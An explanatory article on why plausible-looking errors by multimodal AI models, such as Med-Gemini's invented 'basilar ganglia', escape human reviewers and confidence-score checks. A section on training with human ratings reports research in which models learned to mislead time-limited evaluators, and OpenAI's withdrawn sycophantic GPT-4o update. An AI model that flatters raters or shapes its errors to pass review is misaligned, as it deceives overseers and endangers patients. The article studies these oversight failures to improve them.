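# Why AI errors that match expectations escape human reviewers

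## What these errors are and where a review can fail

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist might read a model's draft report on a scan, or a programmer might read code that a software agent proposes to add. Review depends on the person noticing errors, and how often they do depends a good deal on what the errors look like. A reviewer is more likely to notice a strange mistake than one that looks just like the answer they expected. Multimodal AI models, which take in images as well as text, can easily make mistakes that look right, because training has taught them what people usually write about a given kind of image, and they may write that even when it doesn't match the image they were given.

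### The Med-Gemini case

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of models that it had adapted for medical work from its general-purpose Gemini models. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), the paper on the imaging side of the project, includes a sample report that the model wrote from a CT scan of a head. Among the findings is an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is an area of tissue that has died for want of blood. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help with motor control, learning and emotional processing, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. There are no basilar ganglia. (The next sentence of the same report states that no infarction is seen, presumably meaning a recent one.)

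The paper presents the example containing the phrase as correct. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), the blog post about the work, used the same example and highlighted the finding in green as something the human radiologist had missed. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, according to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). None of them caught the error, but Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also works on AI, did.

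It is a little unclear exactly when Moore caught the error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* dates the paper to 6 May 2024 and the press report to 4 August 2025. Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* puts the delay at over a year. In The Verge's account, however, Moore looked at the paper early on, while its authors were promoting it. The paper still contained the phrase when the article came out.

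Google's explanation shifted. Employees told Moore that "basilar" was a typo, and the company changed it to "basal" in the blog post without announcing the edit. After Moore objected publicly, Google restored the model's original wording and added a caption. According to the caption, "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and the meaning of the report is unchanged. A spokesperson told The Verge that the system had spotted a real pathology and used an incorrect term for it.

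Critics took the error more seriously. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, said, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Doctors typically treat a stroke in the basal ganglia very differently from one involving the basilar artery. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination (content that a model invents without support in its input) than a typo. Jonathan Chen, a physician at Stanford, left open which it was and worried more about how credible such a sentence sounds.

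Google's account of where the word came from is plausible, because "basilar" is a common word in radiology. Elsewhere in the same paper, a radiologist's chest report mentions "left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the base of the lung. If Google is right, the word came from the model's training text, since nothing in a CT scan could favour "basilar" over "basal". That is close to what the critics mean by a hallucination. The real dispute between the two sides is whether the meaning survived. It survives only for a reader who silently corrects the word, and a reader in that habit will also correct words they should have questioned.

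### Errors that look right and errors that look odd

An expectation-matching error is a wrong output that looks like the correct output a reviewer would expect in that situation. An odd error, such as a chest X-ray report that describes a kneecap, looks obviously wrong. Whether an error looks odd depends partly on the reviewer. For example, "basilar ganglia" can look like an ordinary anatomical term to a computer scientist but wrong to a neurologist.

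This error is also easy in one respect, because anyone who knows the anatomy can catch it without opening the scan. Many errors that match expectations leave no such trace in the wording, so a reviewer can find them only by checking the image.

*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* contains an error of this harder kind. From a frontal chest X-ray, the model reported overinflated lungs, flattened diaphragms and an "increased ap diameter", meaning a chest deeper than normal from front to back. All three are signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so the sentence sounds plausible. But radiologists usually judge chest depth from a side view, which the model did not have. The radiologist who reviewed the paper's chest X-ray examples noticed this and called the increased diameter a hallucination, so such errors do not always escape review.

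Another case involves MedGemma, a later Google model. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, gave it an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem and included the patient's age and gender in her question. The model diagnosed the problem correctly. The Verge reports that when she gave it the same image and asked only what it saw, it answered that the X-ray showed "a normal adult chest". That wording is routine in radiology, and nothing in it would prompt a reader to check the ribs again.

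### Measuring a reviewer

Sensitivity and specificity are two standard measures of how well a reader, human or machine, tells cases with a condition from cases without it. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the reader reports as having it. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader reports as clear.

Both measures apply to a reviewer of AI output if "wrong" replaces "diseased". The reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs they correct, and their specificity is the share of correct outputs they leave alone. The escape rate, the share of wrong outputs that pass human review uncorrected, is one minus the sensitivity.

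Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 and needlessly changes 19 of the 950 good ones. Sensitivity is 60%, specificity is 98% and the escape rate is 40%. The reviewer has made the right call on 961 reports, but a reviewer who approved everything unread would have been right on 950. When most output is correct, the rate at which reviewers agree with the model, or are right overall, is a very poor measure of how many errors they let through.

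Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. It can cause errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

Med-Gemini's head CT reports contained mistakes that could lead doctors into errors of both commission and omission. For *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, one radiologist graded 92 of the reports against the original human reports and judged that 53% would have led to correct care. The radiologist also left notes on the cases where only the AI report would have misdirected care. In roughly half of these the model had missed a finding, and in the rest it had invented one, such as a cyst or a subdural haematoma (a bleed between the brain and the skull). Treating an invented bleed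 is an error of commission, while overlooking a real one because the draft does not mention it is an error of omission. Chen worried that people grow complacent with a system that is right most of the time, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments on clinicians.

### Why institutions rely on review, and what EU law requires

Human review makes sense because developers cannot promise that a model will make no mistakes, an expert can often recognise one, and somebody has to answer for the decision. Corrado and Barral wrote that medical systems need thorough evaluation "with human experts in the loop", not just in isolation.

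Some of the people who would have to run such an arrangement are doubtful. Shah told The Verge that he does not trust human reviewers to catch these errors, "or certainly not at every level". Gichoya described pressure to have the AI write the report and the radiologist read it afterwards, and said that the drafts contain so many hallucinations that most radiologists could not work that way. (Her objection assumes that radiologists would notice the hallucinations. The worse case is the one where they find the drafts perfectly workable.)

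Human oversight is also becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Under the AI Act, providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). They must also supply each system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and says overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

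Awareness is a modest requirement, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. In their legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a hospital that did not build the AI system still decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift and whether the AI's draft appears before or after the radiologist's first look.

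The duty does not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The National Law Review reported that the law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The law firm Taylor Wessing places most AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, in the later group.

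Even the 2028 date is unsettled for medicine. The Commission has proposed a reform of the medical device rules that would stop the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, from applying directly to medical AI. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, the TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, urged member states to reject that change.

### Three steps between an error and its correction

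To correct a model's error, a reviewer has to complete three steps. The first is to check the output against the evidence, which may be the scan, the patient's record or, for "basilar ganglia", an anatomy book. The reviewer then has to notice that the two do not match, and finally change or reject the output.

Let *s* be the probability that the reviewer checks a wrong output against the evidence. Let *d* be the probability that the reviewer sees the mismatch, given a check, and *o* the probability that the reviewer acts, given that he or she has seen it. The chance of a correction is the product of the three, so:

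**escape rate = 1 − s · d · o**

Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. It leaves out lucky corrections. It also covers only wrong outputs, so it does not measure specificity, which concerns how often a reviewer spoils a correct output.

Shah gave The Verge an example of a failure at the checking step. A doctor types "ASA 325 mg qd", and the software translates this into a plain instruction for the patient to take an aspirin every day. After enough correct translations, the doctor stops reading them. If the software then mistakes "ASA" for a term from anaesthesia, the doctor will miss even a glaring error.

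The failure is harder to locate in the Med-Gemini case. Google did not directly answer The Verge's question about why the error was missed, and the published page is compatible with a failure at any step of the review. Perhaps nobody read the line closely, or several people read it and misread the word as "basal". Someone may also have noticed the word and dismissed it as a misspelling, which is how Google first described it.

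The figures in this table are invented and serve only to show how the steps combine.

| | Checked (*s*) | Mismatch seen (*d*) | Acted on (*o*) | Corrected (*s·d·o*) | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd error | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 23% |
| Expectation-matching error | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 79% |

The reviewer in the lower row checks half of the wrong outputs that look typical, notices the mismatch in more than half of those checks, and usually acts on it. About four in five of these errors still escape, even though none of the individual rates is very low.

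If a rule succeeded in making the reviewer check every output, *s* would rise to 1, but 58% of the expectation-matching errors would still get through. The share of errors corrected can never be larger than the smallest of the three factors, so a hospital that works only on getting reviewers to check outputs gains little if they don't notice the errors when they check.

Review also changes the mix of errors. If 80 of 100 wrong outputs are odd and 20 match expectations, then on the same invented figures about 18 of the odd ones and about 16 of the others escape. The share that matches expectations therefore rises from 20% before review to about 46% after it. As a result, people who work from approved output face errors that are, on average, harder to spot than the ones the model originally made.

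Some of those people are feeding the output to another AI tool. Shah described a case at his own organisation in which someone recorded a cancer-positive pathology result as negative, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the mistake and basing decisions on it. A person made that mistake, but a tool would repeat an AI error in the same way once a doctor had signed it.

Later sections explain what lowers each factor. Misplaced confidence and the effort required lower *s*, habits of visual search and attention lower *d*, and deference to the machine lowers *o*.

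## How multimodal models make errors that look normal

If Google is right, Med-Gemini learned "basilar ganglia" from its training text. The clearest evidence that such learning can outweigh what an image shows comes from pictures that researchers altered to make the usual answer wrong.

### From an image to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text or actions. It typically combines a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, with a large language model, which produces the answer. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a peacock edited to have three legs. Models often answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible.

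To answer a question about a picture, the software first cuts the picture into small patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another component converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, so the patches and the question form one sequence. This sequence passes through many layers, and in each one a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from the others, giving some more weight than others. Finally, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one.

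Nothing in this process forces the model to base its answer on the legs. The tail feathers are enough to identify a peacock, and the language model has learned from text that birds have two legs. A language prior is what a model has learned is usually true or said, regardless of the current image. When a model follows a language prior that contradicts the image, it makes a prior-driven error.

Wang and colleagues treat the answer as a mixture of different ways of reaching it. With just two ways, recalling the usual number and counting the legs, their equation becomes:

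**P(answer) = w · P(answer | recall) + (1 − w) · P(answer | counting)**

Here *w* is the weight on recall. As an invented example, suppose that *w* is 0.7 and that recall always gives "2", while counting gives "3" with probability 0.8 and "2" with probability 0.15. The model then answers "2" about 75% of the time and "3" 24% of the time, even though it counts fairly well. On an ordinary peacock, recall and counting both give "2", so the answer doesn't reveal which one produced it. For the same reason, training on ordinary photographs does little to favour counting over recall.

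To find out whether models could count the legs at all, Wang and colleagues put worked examples before the question, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the correct answer. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, by 27.2 percentage points on edited images but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image. The researchers also blocked the patches of the image representation that encoded "peacock" or its equivalent. Counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL 32B and by 17.9 points in Gemma 4 31B. Blocking the same number of random patches helped less.

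So these models often had the evidence and gave the usual answer anyway. But the worked examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs, and they didn't reliably improve the counting of eight to sixteen plain shapes. In those cases, the model may just be bad at counting.

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete sentences about images, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for an image of women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. They also asked simpler questions about each image. When four small open models stuck to a wrong guess based on the text alone, they still matched the right people to the right activity 74–89% of the time, but they rejected false pairings only 16–30% of the time. A model often accepted both that the women were playing soccer and that they were playing volleyball. When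 a model got all the simpler questions right, it usually completed the sentence correctly too, although accuracy was about 2–8 points lower where the language prior was very strong.

An expectation can also come from the prompt. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to locate an item in a screenshot, sometimes adding a sentence that named an outdated location. With that sentence, the models got 4–34% of their previously correct answers wrong, compared with 1.5–3.7% when the added text was irrelevant. In 69–99% of these new errors, the models chose the location the sentence named. A clinical request or an old report could plausibly mislead a model reading a scan in the same way, but the experiment covered only screenshots.

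### PriVE-Bench: editing the image so that the usual answer is wrong

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, built a larger test called PriVE-Bench, with 722 original images and 1,469 edited versions in five domains. The existence items remove a part that an object normally has, and the counting items change the number of parts, such as a bird's wings. The fashion items alter logos and monograms, and the industry items alter familiar features of common objects. For these four domains, the researchers took pictures from the web or generated them with AI, then edited them with image-generation models.

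The researchers made the medical items differently, from real MRI scans of brain tumours. MRI can record the same slice in several modes, each of which shows tissue in a different pattern of light and dark. They cut the tumour region out of one mode and pasted in the same region from another. The model has to judge whether the tumour region matches the rest of the slice. Noticing this kind of visual inconsistency is very different from making a diagnosis.

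Every edited image has a correct answer and a prior answer, which would be right if the object were normal. Each response counts as correct, prior-following or other, where "other" includes vague, off-target and contradictory responses. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5, with the average over all eight models in the last column.

| Domain | GPT-5 correct, unedited | GPT-5 correct, edited | GPT-5 prior-following, edited | GPT-5 other, edited | Prior-following, eight-model average |
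|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 5.8% | 43.3% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% | 0.4% | 77.9% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% | 1.2% | 68.4% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% | 2.3% | 59.2% |

GPT-5 gave the usual count for 93.2% of the unedited counting images, where that count was right, and for 84.5% of the edited ones, where it was wrong. Changing the number of parts in the picture rarely changed the answer. The high score on unedited images doesn't prove that GPT-5 can count, because a model that only recalled the usual count would also do well on them.

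The medical result needs a different reading. GPT-5 gave the "normal" answer for 60.8% of the unedited scans and 66.3% of the edited ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. It may not have been able to see the inconsistency at all, in which case there was no visual evidence for the prior to outweigh. For a reviewer the outcome is the same, a confident statement that nothing is unusual, but a developer would need a different fix. (In the industry domain GPT-5 did better on the edited images than on the originals, which a language prior can't explain.)

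Errors of the "other" kind were rare, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that models give the prior answer instead of hedging. They were rare partly because a yes/no question leaves little room for a third answer. The prompts also stated the prior outright, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. The percentages therefore reflect a stress test, and everyday error rates could be much lower.

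Better access to the evidence helped only somewhat. When GPT-5 received the original and edited images side by side, it still followed the prior on 72.7% of counting items. Enlarged views of the relevant region raised Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy across the five domains by 11.8 points, but did little or nothing for most of the open models. The best of these views lowered counting accuracy by 3.1 points on average.

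GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the newest closed models in the comparison, date from 2025. Sun and colleagues considered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but could not complete the runs within their usage quotas. Wang and colleagues report mixed results for two open-weight models from 2026. Without worked examples, on a set that was a little under half edited images, Gemma 4 31B scored 75.2% and Qwen3.5 27B scored 44.1%, well below the older Qwen3-VL 32B at 69.9%. Fang and colleagues found the bias harder to observe in stronger models when the conflict between image and text was simple. These results don't justify assuming either that the closed models of late 2026 fail at GPT-5's rate or that they have stopped failing.

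### Errors that the image did not change

Edited images are artificial, so it helps to know how often priors are involved in errors on ordinary material. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested five proprietary models on 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests, first with the relevant diagram or photograph and then without it. Without the images, the models still averaged 51% (random guessing would give about 26%), mostly by using subject knowledge and eliminating unlikely options.

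On average, 42% of the wrong answers a model gave with the image present were identical to the answer it had given to the same question without the image. Dang and colleagues call these "sticky-prior" errors and interpret them as cases where the model stuck with a guess from the text and ignored the picture.

That interpretation is a little too strong. On a question with four options, chance alone could make the two answers match in up to a third of errors. A model that misreads the diagram may also choose the same wrong option as one that ignores it. These sources must account for some of the 42%, though probably not all of it.

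Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rate of the five models, at 12% of questions, but 47% of its errors were sticky, the highest share. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest share (33%) with a middling error rate. Still, a lower error rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are easier to spot. Gemini 3 Pro made sticky errors on 5.5% of all questions, compared with 15.2% for GPT-4.1, so a reviewer would see fewer of them in total.

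### Leaving out what nobody asked about

A report can also be wrong because it omits something, which is especially hard to notice when the rest looks complete. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested for such omissions with 64 written radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung under pressure, which can kill within minutes). When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the second finding nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

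Between 69% and 75% of the two OpenAI models' responses completed the nodule work-up but left out the dangerous finding. Such a response looks just like a good nodule work-up, and a reviewer who checks whether it answers the question will find that it does.

Even if the models were only following instructions, the omission is an error by the standard that matters to the patient, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would want to hear about a collapsing lung. Shin responds to the point about instructions by arguing that they also produce inattentional blindness in people, who can overlook something plainly visible while they concentrate on an assigned task. The comparison is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the causes are alike.

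Models differed in how often they reported the second finding. GPT-5 never mentioned it when asked about the nodule, although only nine pairs of responses were usable for that comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of scenarios, and in 96% even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting dangers during training, but he did not test this.

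In a second experiment, Shin pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest pictures and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the picture. This evidence is weaker because the experiment used only 12 source pictures, two of which turned out not to be X-rays, and a pasted star isn't a disease. In both experiments, two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the responses, with spot checks by Shin. Still, the experiments show that a model can leave out a finding it is able to report.

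### How training on approval can favour plausible errors

A model's language priors come mainly from its initial training on text and images. Developers then usually adjust the model using human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

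The ratings record what people approved, which includes some wrong answers. Suppose raters miss errors at the invented rates from the previous section, 23% for odd errors and 79% for expectation-matching ones. Making an odd error look normal would then raise the answer's chance of approval by 56 percentage points, while correcting the normal-looking error would add at most 21 more. Training on those ratings would therefore reward a model more for making its errors look normal than for correcting them, even if nobody intended to deceive.

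Wen and colleagues tested this on text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks. The models were small by current standards.

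In a later case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Flattery is a different fault from a plausible mistake, but the incident showed that training on users' approval can pull a widely used model away from what its developer wants. Neither case involved images, so the claim that training on ratings makes errors in scan reports harder to spot is a reasonable guess from the evidence on text.

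### When the model and the reviewer make the same mistake

Review works best when the reviewer tends to be right where the model is wrong. This may not hold for errors that match expectations. A medical model learns from reports that radiologists wrote, and radiologists learned from similar cases and reports. Both have learned that a certain kind of scan is nearly always normal, so both may miss the rare abnormal one.

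The effect can be large even if the model has no influence on the reviewer. Suppose that each of them, working alone, would misread 50 of 1,000 scans. If their errors were independent, both would misread only two or three of the same scans. Now suppose that 100 of the scans are unusual, and that each makes 40 of their 50 errors among those 100. Each then has a 40% chance of misreading any given unusual scan, and both will misread about 16 of them. The share of the model's errors that the reviewer would also make rises from 5% to about 32%. (These figures are invented too.)

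PriVE-Bench shows that models often give the usual answer when it is wrong, at least under pressure, and VMMU suggests that something similar happens on ordinary exam questions. Researchers have measured these errors in models, but the claim that humans err on the same cases is an inference. Shin argues that a model's omissions and a reviewer's complacency can compound each other, but none of his experiments included a reviewer.

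Edited images can't show how far model and human errors coincide, because people find many of them easy. Wang and colleagues kept an image in their main test set only if two people both gave the intended answer without being told it. This was a sensible way to make sure that the answer was visible, but it also removed any image that fooled either of them. The two people were also looking for the answer themselves, whereas a reviewer usually starts from the model's answer. To measure the overlap, researchers would need to have the model and several unaided experts read the same difficult scans, then count how often they made the same mistake.

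## Why confidence scores do not flag these errors

When reviewers can't check every answer, developers attach a confidence score to each one, send the low-scoring answers to a person and let the rest through. This works badly for prior-driven errors, because a strong language prior tends to make the model both wrong and confident.

### Where the scores come from

Developers can compute a confidence score from token probabilities (a token is a word or a piece of one). The score might be the probability of the answer's tokens, or be based on entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

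Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is, say from 0 to 10. This stated confidence is just more generated text, so it is available from any model, including those whose developers don't reveal token probabilities.

Developers can also ask the same question several times, letting the software pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and check whether the answers agree. A common version of this check, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "a bag" and "it's a bag" count as agreement.

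The three-legged peacock from the previous section shows how all of these measures can fail. Suppose the model puts a weight of 0.95 on recalling the usual number of legs and 0.05 on counting them, and that counting would give "2" with probability 0.15. The model then answers "2" with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 96%, which is also its token-based confidence in this wrong answer. Ten repeated samples come from the same distribution, so there is about a 65% chance that all ten answers are "2". Stated confidence doesn't have to follow this arithmetic, but the model can also write "9 out of 10" without counting the legs.

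### Calibration is not the same as flagging errors

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. Among answers with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

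**ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|**

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5.

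A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 90% is perfectly calibrated (ECE of zero), but its scores cannot help a reviewer decide which answers to check (AUROC of 0.5).

A less extreme case is easier to mistake for success. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and that a threshold sends the 83 least confident to a person. (The figures are invented.)

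| | Sent to a person | Let through | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Share correct | 60% | 93% | 90% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 93% | 90% |

If every answer in a group has the same score, the ECE is about 0.3 percentage points, which is excellent, but the AUROC is only 0.64. The threshold does help, since the 83 answers it selects for checking contain 33 errors, while a random 83 would contain about eight. But the other 67 of the 100 errors are among the answers that nobody checks. In the escape-rate formula, *s* is therefore 0.33, and at least 67% of the errors escape however good the reviewer is.

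The 917 answers would not look suspicious in a calibration report, because the confidence score implies that 7% of them are wrong, and 7% are. The score doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

### When the image contradicts the prior

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the three sources of confidence on questions designed to expose language priors. The VILP test set has 900 questions, and in two-thirds of them the image contradicts the answer the wording suggests. The VLM-are-biased set has 458 misleading examples that can lead a model to rely on memorised associations. The table shows AUROC for two small open models.

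| Source of confidence | VILP, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VILP, Gemma3-4B | VLM-are-biased, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLM-are-biased, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.521 | 0.503 | 0.722 | 0.600 |
| Token entropy | 0.507 | 0.528 | 0.537 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.535 | 0.660 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Answers to noisy copies of the image | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.826 | 0.776 |

All three ordinary confidence scores for Qwen2.5-VL were close to chance on VILP. All except token entropy did better on VLM-are-biased, so a strong prior doesn't always make a score uninformative.

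To see why repeated samples agreed on wrong answers, Huy and colleagues took the VILP questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong and measured how sharply defined the model's internal representation of each image was. When the representation was sharply defined, the repeated answers varied little. Adding faint random noise to the image made them vary more. The method in the last row therefore repeats the question with ten slightly noisy copies of the image and measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. It had the highest AUROC in every column, but 0.65 on VILP is a weak basis for deciding which answers to leave unchecked.

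Unanimous errors may persist in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied nine text-only Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all repeated the model's original wrong answer. As the models grew, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. If this holds for newer models, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

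In four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. That drop follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. The AUROC for token probability also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, which is more informative.

A different model may be a better check than more samples from the same one. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But these were trivia and science questions, where models can have different gaps in their knowledge. Nearly every model has learned that birds have two legs, so a second model would often confirm the kind of mistake that PriVE-Bench exposed.

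### Separate scores for vision and reasoning

A single score also doesn't tell a reviewer where to look. A model can misread a diagram and then reason correctly from the misreading, or read it correctly and make a mistake in the arithmetic. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to describe the image, reason about it, and then state a separate confidence for each part. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

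**overall = 2 × vision × reasoning ÷ (vision + reasoning)**

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. With a vision score of 0.2 and a reasoning score of 1, it is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.6.

The data had no labels for whether each description was accurate, so the researchers trained the vision score by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much the model's word probabilities changed. They rewarded high vision confidence when hiding the image made a large difference and the model's probabilities were concentrated on few words, and low confidence in the opposite case.

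Across 13 benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and other school or university subjects, the method cut the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. The best competing method reached an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694. Accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%.

The researchers also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems. The original model's reported confidence averaged 0.93 with the images and still averaged 0.70 without them. After VL-Calibration training, the averages were 0.83 with the images and 0.22 without them.

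Some confident errors remained. Xiao and colleagues examined a sample of 1,000 answers by hand and categorized the wrong ones with an overall confidence above 0.40, a low bar for calling an answer confident. Most often, the model had described something absent or misperceived what was there. Flawed reasoning was the next most common error, and in the remaining cases a prior overrode the evidence in the image. These categories probably understate the role of priors. A model that follows a prior can write "the peacock has two legs" in its description, and a person sorting the errors would reasonably label that a misperception.

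### Whether the score reflects the answer

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision score reflects the model's assessment of its own description of the image. They took what the model had written before it stated its confidence and replaced parts of it with different versions. They did this with Qwen3-VL-4B and its VL-Calibration version on four sets of maths problems. The table shows how often the confidence distribution barely changed when they replaced each part.

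| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

After VL-Calibration training, replacing the description usually barely changed the confidence scores. Hiding more of the written reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. Confidence also did not reliably drop after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In the original model, it moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of such cases.

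Yang and colleagues argue that a model can be well calibrated without assessing its own work if it has learned how often it gets each kind of question right. Such scores could still be useful. VL-Calibration improved the ranking of right and wrong answers, and its scores fell sharply when the image was missing. Both sets of results are consistent with scores that depend mostly on the image and the question, and much less on what the model wrote. If so, a question that looks routine will get a high score whether or not the model answers it correctly, so the scores are a poor way to find errors that look routine.

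Deliberate tampering can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found in four open models that exactly the same answer could carry either high or low confidence. This doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use, but it does mean that the answer alone doesn't determine the confidence score.

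### Asking again without the image

None of the ordinary scores measures directly whether the image affected the answer. An image-removed comparison does. The basic procedure is short:

1. Ask the model the question with the image, and record its answer and, if available, the probabilities of the possible answers.
2. Replace the image with a blank one, keep the wording identical, and ask again.
3. Compare the two results.
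4. Flag the answer if it stayed the same or the probabilities hardly changed.

Comparing only the answers works with any model, and it is how Dang and colleagues identified "sticky-prior" errors in exam questions. Comparing probabilities gives a graded result. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where *P* is the distribution with the image, *Q* is the distribution without it, and *H* is entropy:

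**JSD = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − ½ (H(P) + H(Q))**

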